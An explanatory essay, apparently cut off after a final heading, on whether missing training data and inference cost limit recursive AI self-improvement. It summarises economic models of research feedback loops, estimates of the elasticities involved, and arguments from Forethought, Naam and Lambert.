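# Missing data and inference cost as near-term limits on AI systems that improve themselves

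## How an AI system could improve itself, and where data and inference enter

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design even cleverer machines. It was a thought experiment for decades but is now partly practice, because AI companies give much of their programming, and a growing part of their experimental work, to models they have already built. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026.

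Whether self-improvement speeds up, levels off or stalls depends on what limits it. Chips and electricity are the obvious candidates. Two other possible limits are part of the process itself: the data a model needs to learn what it does not yet know, and the cost of running the model once it exists. AI systems can work on both, so an improvement in either may help produce the next one.

### From text to a working model

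A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word or part of a rare one. The model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training that store the information the model can use without looking anything up. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more.

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After trillions of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, many facts and several programming languages. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers.

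Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic scorer grades them, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. A set of tasks with such a scorer is called a reinforcement learning environment. One task can consist of a broken program and the tests that a repaired version must pass, so nobody has to write out the repair. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI* that the stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

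Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Inference means running the trained model to produce output one token at a time, and each token takes computation. A model that reasons for an hour before it answers therefore uses far more computation than one that replies at once.

A laboratory uses its computing power to train the models it will release, to run experiments (trial runs that test research ideas) and for inference, both for customers and for the AI systems that work on its own research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI put 90 per cent of its 2024 research computing into experimental runs and 10 per cent into final training runs. They found no public data on what laboratories spend on inference for research. Their only related evidence is OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its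 research computing devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at one per cent or less, but after that growth it could still have been only one per cent, or most of the total.

### Assistance, automation and acceleration

Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" vary. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Genewein and colleagues apply it to any process in which AI helps AI research and the improved systems then help more. By their definition, weak forms already exist, such as automated search for better network designs. The wider definition suits a study of limits better, because a shortage can slow progress long before the process runs without humans.

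When AI assists research, people still choose the problems and judge the results, while the system writes code and runs trials. Most current work at Anthropic seems to be of this sort. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the company's internal data in autumn 2026 and was told that research advanced mainly with AI help rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Such help can make researchers much faster without speeding up the laboratory as much, because research needs computing power as well as labour. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that Anthropic's researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for the company's research as a whole to run twice as fast.

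Full automation is a stricter standard. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost. Whether a system meets this definition therefore depends partly on the cost of inference. A system that matches a good researcher but costs fifty times the salary does not meet it, though cheaper inference alone could change that with no gain in ability. A laboratory might keep employing people even after its research becomes automatable, because of regulation or because it is slow to change.

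Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up through AI's own contribution, with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or staff. It requires that a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability) raise the pace of further improvements by more than one per cent. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, progress could still slow down in a laboratory with no human researchers. An "intelligence explosion" therefore need not follow once machines can design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

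### One turn of the data loop

Suppose an AI model writes good code but makes mistakes when building financial models in spreadsheets. Its developers first test it on a few hundred gradable spreadsheet tasks that were not in the training data. Then they read the failures, since a low score does not show what is missing. The model may lack a fact, such as how a certain tax works, or a skill, such as linking three accounts so that they balance. Or it may have both but lose track halfway through. Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that a laboratory is unusually well placed when the weakness lies in AI research itself, because that work happens in-house and developers can watch the model fail at the real job.

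Next they need data that addresses the failure. They can collect it from people, as OpenAI reportedly did when it paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. They can generate it by having a model think for a long time and write out a careful solution. Or they can build a reinforcement learning environment around the task and let the model practise.

A model can write useful training examples for its successor by using more computation on each example than the successor will use to answer. With a hundred attempts or an hour of reasoning, a model sometimes reaches a solution that it would miss on the first try. Training on the successes builds those solutions into the weights, and the next model starts from there. This does not work for plain facts, because a model cannot work out last week's interest rate by reasoning if it has never seen it. Somebody has to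 supply it from outside.

Genewein and colleagues point to evidence that naive repeated training on a model's own output leads to a plateau and even to degeneration. Improvement therefore depends on filtering out wrong answers. Developers recalculate the spreadsheet, run the code, compare the result with a known answer, have another model grade it, or pay an expert to review it. These checks differ greatly in cost and in how easily they let a wrong answer through.

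Developers train the model on the data that passes grading, usually mixed with older material so that it does not lose earlier skills, and test it again on both new and old tasks. If the gain holds, the improved model writes and grades the data for the next round.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, ran a pure version of this loop. It played against itself, searched possible continuations to find better moves than its network's first guess, and trained the network to choose those moves. Its data improved while its basic design stayed the same. But the rules of a board game make it possible to determine the winner automatically and without error, and few tasks outside games can be scored this way.

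### One turn of the efficiency loop

The goal of the other loop is to make a working model cheaper to run. Engineers first profile the model by measuring where the time goes while it serves requests. A chip may be doing arithmetic, or it may be waiting for weights from memory or results from other chips. Utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a program uses, falls whenever the chip waits.

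An engineer or a model then writes a change based on the profile. They might rewrite a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip. They might store the weights with fewer digits, so that less data has to move from memory, or group more users' requests so that one read from memory serves them all.

Then they measure speed and quality together. A rewritten kernel should give the same output as before, apart from small rounding differences, so a correctness test may be enough. Storing weights with fewer digits does change the output. The damage might not show on easy questions but still spoil a long chain of reasoning, so the developers have to rerun their capability tests. Price per token can also mislead, because a model that costs half as much per token but needs twice as many tokens to finish a job saves no money. If the change passes, the company tries it on a small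 part of its traffic, then on all of it, and profiles again, because a different part of the system is now probably the slowest.

Anthropic tests each new model on a small version of the middle of this loop. Claude must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. However, people set the test's goal in advance, the code trains a model rather than serving one, and nobody deploys the result. Production code that engineers have tuned for years presumably has less room for speedup.

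### How the loops join

Inference connects the two. A laboratory might use 1,000 chips to run 10,000 AI researchers at once, ten per chip. If the efficiency loop halves the computation per token, the laboratory can run 20,000 researchers on the same chips, or keep 10,000 and move 500 chips to experiments.

Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of synthetic data, which is training data written by a model. The saving is smaller if people check the data. When human review makes up half the cost of each checked example, halving the price of inference cuts the total by only a quarter. Reinforcement learning benefits more directly. Much of the computing in a training run is inference, used to generate the model's attempts at a task, so the same budget buys more attempts.

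The data loop contributes to the efficiency loop. An environment of kernel-writing tasks, scored partly on speed, trains the skill of writing fast kernels, which makes models cheaper to run. Better data can also let a small model do what only a large one could before, and a small model costs less to run.

Even if AI labour is cheap, other constraints remain. Experiments take time and chips no matter who designs them, and Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run increasingly large experiments and wait for the results. They also consider it an open question how much adding more near-identical models would help, and warn that more advanced models may each need much more computing power, which would reduce the savings from using AI labour. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast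 as Claude writes it.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, divides data shortages into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Cheaper inference helps with some of these more than others.

In a shortage of quantity, a developer needs more of what it already has, such as more coding environments of the same difficulty. Cheap inference helps a good deal here because a model can produce almost endless variations on a pattern.

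When the quality of the data is too low, they cover the right skill but don't teach it well enough. For example, a collection of hard mathematics problems might have answers that lack detail, and would need expert step-by-step solutions. A model can write such solutions if it has time to think and something reliable to check them against, so cheap inference helps only to the extent that the solutions can be reliably checked.

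Coverage fails when the training data lacks the knowledge or skill altogether. A model may have been trained on thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but never on the steps an analyst takes to build one, or it may have no data on how to operate the machines in a particular factory. Cheap inference probably helps least with this problem, because the missing information is outside the model and someone has to record it.

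### Slowing and stopping

A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits progress even when the other inputs grow. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement is about how much a bottleneck would slow it. As an invented example, suppose that four successive, equally large improvements would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months if no input were scarce.

| Effect of the shortage | Months for each improvement | Does progress still accelerate? |
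|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Yes |
| One delay of six months | 12, 12, 3, 1.5 | Yes, after the delay |
| Every step takes 50 per cent longer | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | Yes |
| The burden doubles at each step | 12, 12, 12, 12 | No |
| A needed input runs out after two steps | 12, 6, then nothing | No |

Forethought gives an example of a delay that happens once. Today's models understand today's methods because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When AI systems invent a new method, no such material exists, and models still need far more examples than people do. Progress slows until training techniques improve enough for models to learn a new method from little material, and then the delay ends. The same essay uses the 50 per cent figure to make the point that a constant handicap lengthens the whole process, but each step still takes less time than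 the one before.

In the fourth row, the growing burden cancels the acceleration even though nothing runs out. If the burden tripled at each step instead of doubling, the improvements would take 12, 18, 27 and 40.5 months, so progress would keep slowing without any single obstacle blocking it.

A hard limit is easiest to picture for inference. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel running at 50 per cent efficiency, which can improve by at most a factor of two. Inference could still become cheaper in other ways, such as through a smaller model or a different design. Genewein and colleagues think a data shortage could slow progress without fundamentally blocking it, provided that simulation and data generation keep pace with computing power. Nobody has settled which row of the table describes the next few years. Infobae reported that METR saw nothing in algorithms, computing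 power or data that would greatly slow progress at Anthropic over the following twelve months, but that METR was not confident in that conclusion.

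## Economic models of when one scarce input stops the loop

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research labour turns into new ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, L for research labour, and Ȧ for the amount by which A grows in a given time. Then

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. It is one if doubling the staff doubles the pace, and lower if the new people partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and A quadruples, the same staff add efficiency twice as fast in absolute terms, but percentage growth halves because the existing stock is four times as large.

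Exponents of this kind are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in one input. With a fixed staff, percentage growth speeds up only if the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is above one, so that each discovery makes later ones much easier. Economists have found values well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms have also found values too low for growth to accelerate without some further feedback. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress.

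### The core feedback loop

AI research has a second path from A back to Ȧ. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and that model does more of the research. The strength of this path is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose, for example, that one per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and each per cent of capability raises the pace of improvement by 0.8 per cent. The path then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the existing stock of ideas contributes another 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress still slows, whereas a total of 1.1 would make it accelerate.

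To connect this to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one quantity, research effort. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes a product of three factors:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is λ/β. When efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate, growth in research effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so we can estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

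### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, basing the figure for effort on staff numbers and stocks of chips. These rates imply a return to research of 1, so doubling research effort doubles efficiency.

Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Scores rise with the natural logarithm of training compute at a slope of about 6.5, so ten times the compute goes with about 15 more points. If better algorithms work exactly like extra compute, the same slope applies to algorithmic efficiency.

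The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure is rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, and 0.09 times 6.5 is a little under 0.6. On these numbers, the loop has somewhat more than half the required strength.

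The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high and say they have almost no evidence for the factor it stands in for. It also measures engineers' productivity, whereas research effort includes experiment compute. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. But the 9 per cent figure is an average over a period in which the tools kept improving, so the latest point was probably worth more than the first.

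The estimate of the return to research is hardly more certain, since published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than threefold to tenfold a year. With tenfold progress and the same growth in effort, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. The estimated 9 per cent would then exceed the threshold, reversing the paper's tentative conclusion.

Treating algorithms as if they were compute is also a problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic gains are much larger in big training runs than in small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing once they needed larger runs than the available compute allowed, and the 6.5 would fall to zero until the laboratory got more chips. But laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their runs kept growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they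 would have reason to look for algorithms that help without larger runs.

In a note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much of the budget inference would have to take

Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate the missing factor, by tying it directly to inference. They calculate the size of the AI workforce as K × C^γ, where K is the inference compute a laboratory uses for research and C is capability. The exponent γ (gamma) determines how much a gain in capability adds to the workforce. If γ is 0.3, one more ECI point adds as much as about a third more inference compute.

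A laboratory that spends its budget well shifts money between inputs until the last dollar buys the same amount of research everywhere. At that point, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If inference takes 20 per cent of the research budget, one per cent more AI labour raises research effort by 0.2 per cent. This gives

response of research effort to capability = γ × inference's share of research spending

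Estimates from 2023 imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues do not take the calculation further. Dividing the threshold of 0.154 by 0.3 gives 51 per cent, so at the top of the range inference must take about half of all research spending before the loop sustains itself. Dividing by 0.15 gives 103 per cent, which is more than the whole budget. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress. Only the 15 per cent figure comes from the paper.

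| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Effort gain needed per ECI point | Inference share needed if γ is 0.3 | Inference share needed if γ is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | 61% | Impossible |
| 3 times | 15% | 51% | Impossible |
| 10 times | 7% | 24% | 49% |

By the same formula, the 9 per cent figure implies that inference accounted for 29 per cent of research spending if γ is 0.3, or 58 per cent if γ is 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the share is still low. So either the fourfold gain is too high, γ is too low, or laboratories have been spending less on inference than its value to them would justify. The third explanation would fit OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference grew a hundredfold in six months.

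The model so far holds the cost of inference fixed. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues let research improve inference efficiency too. More capable models find cheaper ways to run models, cheaper inference supplies more AI labour, and that labour improves the training algorithms. The strength of this path adds to that of the core loop, so the total could exceed one even if the core loop alone does not. With the core loop at just under 0.6, the inference path would have to supply a little over 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues think this path is weak at present, because AI agents given larger budgets for a training-speed task soon stopped finding improvements.

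### Substitutes and complements

Inference's share of spending will change as AI labour gets cheaper, and how it changes depends on whether that labour can replace the other inputs to research.

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio in which a firm uses two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one.

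The elasticity of substitution makes a very large difference when one input becomes abundant. Suppose labour and experiment compute start out equally important, and a laboratory gets 100 times as much labour with no more compute. If the elasticity is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. If it is 0.5, effort nearly doubles, and more labour can never take it past double. As the price of AI labour falls, its share of the laboratory's budget grows in the first case but shrinks in the second, where experiments become the main expense and the 51 per cent in the table moves further out of reach.

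Adding researchers, human or artificial, could plausibly make up for a shortage of chips in some AI research, because they can design experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But if an idea must be tested in a model close to the size of the best existing ones, careful design cannot replace the chips needed for the test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which case holds. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and staff are probably substitutes.

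With raw compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58. When Whitfill and Wu instead used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its large training runs, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments perfect complements. The results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose even faster than wages.

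If compute and research labor are substitutes, a software intelligence explosion is at least possible. If they are complements, it requires ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a constant human staff could cause an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. More efficient algorithms would not remove the compute shortage. They reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they also make the frontier runs that experiments must imitate more efficient by the same proportion. Learning to predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones would ease the shortage.

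The data cannot settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training. Their result would be the same with any other constant fraction, but keeping the fraction constant fixes the number of frontier experiments at the same value every year, and that number is one of the two inputs whose changes they wanted to study. Their staff counts do not separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and salary websites. Even the more optimistic result is fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the two inputs complements, when they calculated the price of compute in another way. With data from 2020 onwards only, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67.

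### Two ways a spurt can end

A loop can also be strong enough at first and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways this could happen, and both apply to inference.

One is that costs add up. Suppose research has two kinds of cost and AI reduces only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on staff and experiments and $40 million on inference. If inference becomes ten times cheaper, the same research costs $64 million instead of $100 million, which makes the laboratory 1.56 times as efficient. Another tenfold cut saves only $3.6 million and raises efficiency by a further 6 per cent. With free inference, the laboratory would be 1.67 times as efficient as it was at the start.

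The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to inference efficiency equals inference's share of the cost. This share starts at 40 per cent, falls to about 6 per cent after the first tenfold cut in inference cost, and is below 1 per cent after the second. Since the loop's strength depends on this elasticity, the loop weakens each time inference becomes more efficient. Once the share is very small, each doubling of inference efficiency roughly halves it. Progress on inference could then keep accelerating overall efficiency only if the elasticity of new ideas with respect to the stock of past ideas were above 2, and economists usually find that it is less than 1.

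The figure of 1.56 applies to a laboratory that does the same mix of work as before. If AI labour can replace some of the experiments, the laboratory will shift work to the cheaper input and gain more. The adding-up formula describes perfect complements, so how far it applies depends on how easily AI labour can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle.

The loop can also end because it reaches a low ceiling on improvement, as with the kernel at 50 per cent efficiency, which can get only twice as fast. If that doubling were the only possible improvement in the example above, the inference cost would fall from $40 million to $20 million and total efficiency would rise by a factor of 1.25.

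Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion using different mathematics. He compares how much each improvement raises research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. As with Cunningham and colleagues, gains amplify when the ratio of the first to the second is above one. In his main model, research gets harder without limit as capability nears the frontier of the current approach, so any amplification eventually ends. A new architecture or theory can move the frontier and start another spurt.

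Even a short spurt can speed up progress considerably. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the ratio exceeds one only briefly, yet capability gets halfway to the frontier in about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the model's main quantities.

### If AI does all the research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen once AI systems could run the whole development cycle themselves. They argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

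Full automation simplifies the condition. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues' second and third factors multiply to one, compared with their estimate of under 0.6 for the recent past. That leaves only the return to research, which this literature calls r, and progress speeds up if r is above one.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, take up this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Using the average values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months if r stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared.

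The evidence for an r above one is thin. In two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval extends well below one, to 0.73 and 0.38. The timing also depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu do not allow λ to exceed one, because people who work in parallel tend to duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at one and the same r, the tenfold speedup would take longer, but still only about 23 months.

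Chan and colleagues list the likely errors in the estimates of r. The estimates come from years in which compute grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from chips, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. The estimates also measure training efficiency, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends directly on inference efficiency. Nobody knows whether the same research effort improves both equally.

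*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability from efficiency, which r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, since neither can replace the other.

If AI can do only half of the tasks and people have to do the rest, even unlimited inference would raise research output no more than about sixfold, using Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61. Scarce inference can also limit the gains from greater capability. If a laboratory's chips supply three times as much labour as its staff, then once AI can do 75 per cent of the tasks, learning to do more of them adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Only more efficient inference would then help.

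When Tadepalli fits the model to past data, the return is 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is probably the bottleneck. The uncertainty intervals for both estimates include values below one. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of simulations with randomly drawn inputs, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress. The model leaves out shortages of training compute and experiment compute, so the 49 per cent reflects only whether AI labour can take over from human labour.

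The time each trip around the loop takes is a further constraint. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability can grow towards infinity at a fixed date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though laboratories can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch. Long runs make growth to infinity unlikely, but capability could still grow faster than exponentially.

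### Two sceptics

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and futurist, expects very rapid AI progress but no explosion. He estimates from current data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks runaway growth would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

That is much more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9 per cent, which would need to rise only about 1.7 times. But their other formula can produce Naam's range. If inference takes 10 per cent of research spending, the loop must become 5.1 times stronger with a γ of 0.3, and 10.3 times stronger with a γ of 0.15. If inference takes 30 per cent, the loop must become only 1.7 to 3.4 times stronger. A gap of 5 to 10 times is therefore a poor guide to how far away acceleration is, because a laboratory can change its spending in months. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters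 have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, remains agnostic because the case rests on so many assumptions.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models already help to improve themselves, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, he argues that an explosion requires a closed loop, larger gains with each generation, and no losses between generations. He expects friction to prevent all three.

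Part of the friction is that agents do well with a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test set, while leading researchers balance many goals at once. A lower error does not always make a model more useful to people. Lambert recalls that during his doctorate people were excited about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job. He also expects people to keep disputing who gets chips and money, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

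Lambert's strongest point is about the limits of parallel work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a model needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work, that output would match the daily work of 20 million researchers, assuming that expert-quality models cost no more to run than today's. Lambert doubts that anyone could use so many. A researcher may manage three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and he expects AI managers to have the same problem. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.

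He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that has the same form as the adding-up formula above. If half of a project has to happen in sequence, even 20 million workers can make it at most twice as fast.

One reader replied that better models will write better synthetic data, and that mathematics alone offers a nearly unlimited supply. That is reasonable for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the work, but less so for research judgement, which Lambert considers the scarce skill. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation overcomes the tasks that are hard to automate, but they have no data on which tasks those are.

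Lambert's argument also requires the friction to grow, because a constant loss at each step only means that the loop must be stronger to keep going. He claims that losses increase as laboratories add more compute and agents. In the Jones equation, that would mean a λ below one that keeps falling. Chan and colleagues concede that economists have tested such equations on research fields growing by a few per cent a year, not on sudden increases in labour of this size.

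### Where missing data fits

Cunningham and colleagues include data in their diagrams as an input to capability, but they don't give it a value in their calibration. They found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data. If capability needs data that better algorithms cannot replace, the 6.5 figure will fall as that data runs short.

They also consider an uneven outcome in which AI becomes very good at optimizing algorithms, where a test quickly shows what works, while a shortage of data holds back its abilities elsewhere. The research loop could then accelerate with little effect on the wider economy. Chan and colleagues draw a similar contrast between AI research, where agents can rapidly test their changes, and biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive.

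A company can pay to relieve such a shortage. If better models bring in more revenue, it can buy more data and chips, which both raise capability again. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of their calibration, mainly for simplicity and because they expect it to be slower. Even so, a loop that stalls on one scarce input can start again once the company has bought more of it.

### What only laboratories can measure

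Even without figures from inside the laboratories, the models can show that some arguments fail. For example, rapid progress does not prove that an explosion has begun, because in Burtsev's model more money or staff speeds up research without bringing the loop any closer to sustaining itself. The models also help identify which unknowns matter most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

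These economic models cannot give a trustworthy probability. The 49 per cent figure reflects how widely Tadepalli's inputs range, and the model behind it leaves out two of the possible bottlenecks.

Laboratories should be able to provide some of the missing numbers easily, because they know, or could work out, how their research spending is split between staff, experiments and inference. If a laboratory published the split every few months, anyone could see how close inference's share was to the 51 per cent in the table, or to the 24 per cent that would be enough if algorithms improve tenfold a year.

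Substitution is harder to measure because measuring it requires an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their compute, or both.

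## Arguments over whether missing data would slow or stop self-improvement

The economic models put no value on data, so the case for a data bottleneck depends on arguments about what AI systems would have to learn and where they could learn it. The research group Forethought argues in its essay on data bottlenecks that missing data would slow an intelligence explosion but would not stop progress from accelerating.

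Forethought expects three phases. First, laboratories keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research. Next comes a software intelligence explosion, in which better software drives very fast progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Finally, AI learns most other jobs in the economy. Forethought makes its confident claims about the last two phases. It concedes that data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research, so its conclusion may not apply to the next few years.

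### The same ability from less data

AI progress has so far relied on exponential growth in training data, which cannot continue indefinitely. Forethought replies that forecasts of a software explosion are extrapolated from a different trend, in which models need less and less compute and data to reach a given ability. More experiments don't require more data, because a laboratory can use the same data in every trial. Forethought does allow that data could increase in reinforcement learning, where a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets a single score. Scoring the steps in between would get more out of each task.

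This argument is convincing about the quantity of data, but it makes quality more important. Researchers measure software progress by how much less compute a new model needs to match an old one, and cleaner training data reduces the compute needed, just as a better algorithm does. Forethought finds it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large fraction of the measured gains. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) calls the record of purely algorithmic improvements fairly weak. If this is right, the forecasts rest on an unstated assumption that developers will keep finding better data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the role of data in past gains. For example, a laboratory could train an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data, then see which change helps more.

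Forethought also concedes that some algorithms only help in larger training runs. If software would improve half as fast without growth in training compute, the return to research (r) would halve. Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r would fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.6 and 0.95, too low for progress to accelerate. Forethought classes this as a shortage of compute, which it covers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but the explosion would fail however the shortage is classed.

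### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily derive from human experts or from things people have built. An expert's step-by-step record of designing a machine-learning experiment is at about this level, and a skilled undergraduate's is below it.

Most improvements in data so far have moved its quality closer to the ceiling. Developers filter out bad text, then pay for better material. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers at around $150 an hour. Mercor, a marketplace for expert work, reportedly had gross revenue of roughly $2 billion a year by mid-2026, though Forethought warns that such figures considerably overstate how much top-level expertise goes into training.

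Once AI matches the best human work, it has no better human examples to copy. To improve further, it would have to use scarce compute to reason its way to better demonstrations than any it was trained on, or build tasks that teach it to write better software than anyone has written. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Experts can already write tasks that nobody can solve but whose answers people can verify. If a model solves one, its solution is training data that people could not have produced themselves.

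Missing data may have only a small effect on self-improvement. In many areas, data has been approaching the ceiling for some time, and Forethought thinks it plausible that progress there has not slowed. That would be weak evidence of a small effect, because a developer whose data is close to the ceiling can still hire people who are better than the model.

Forethought also considers a version in which data gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling. Today's pace would then already include a small extra slowdown every year. Those slowdowns would end once AI passed the ceiling, and progress would accelerate more than the forecasts imply. Forethought prefers the version with a sudden change, because extracting what experts know differs from constructing data from scratch. In both versions, the difficulty stops rising once AI passes the ceiling.

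### The paradigm tax

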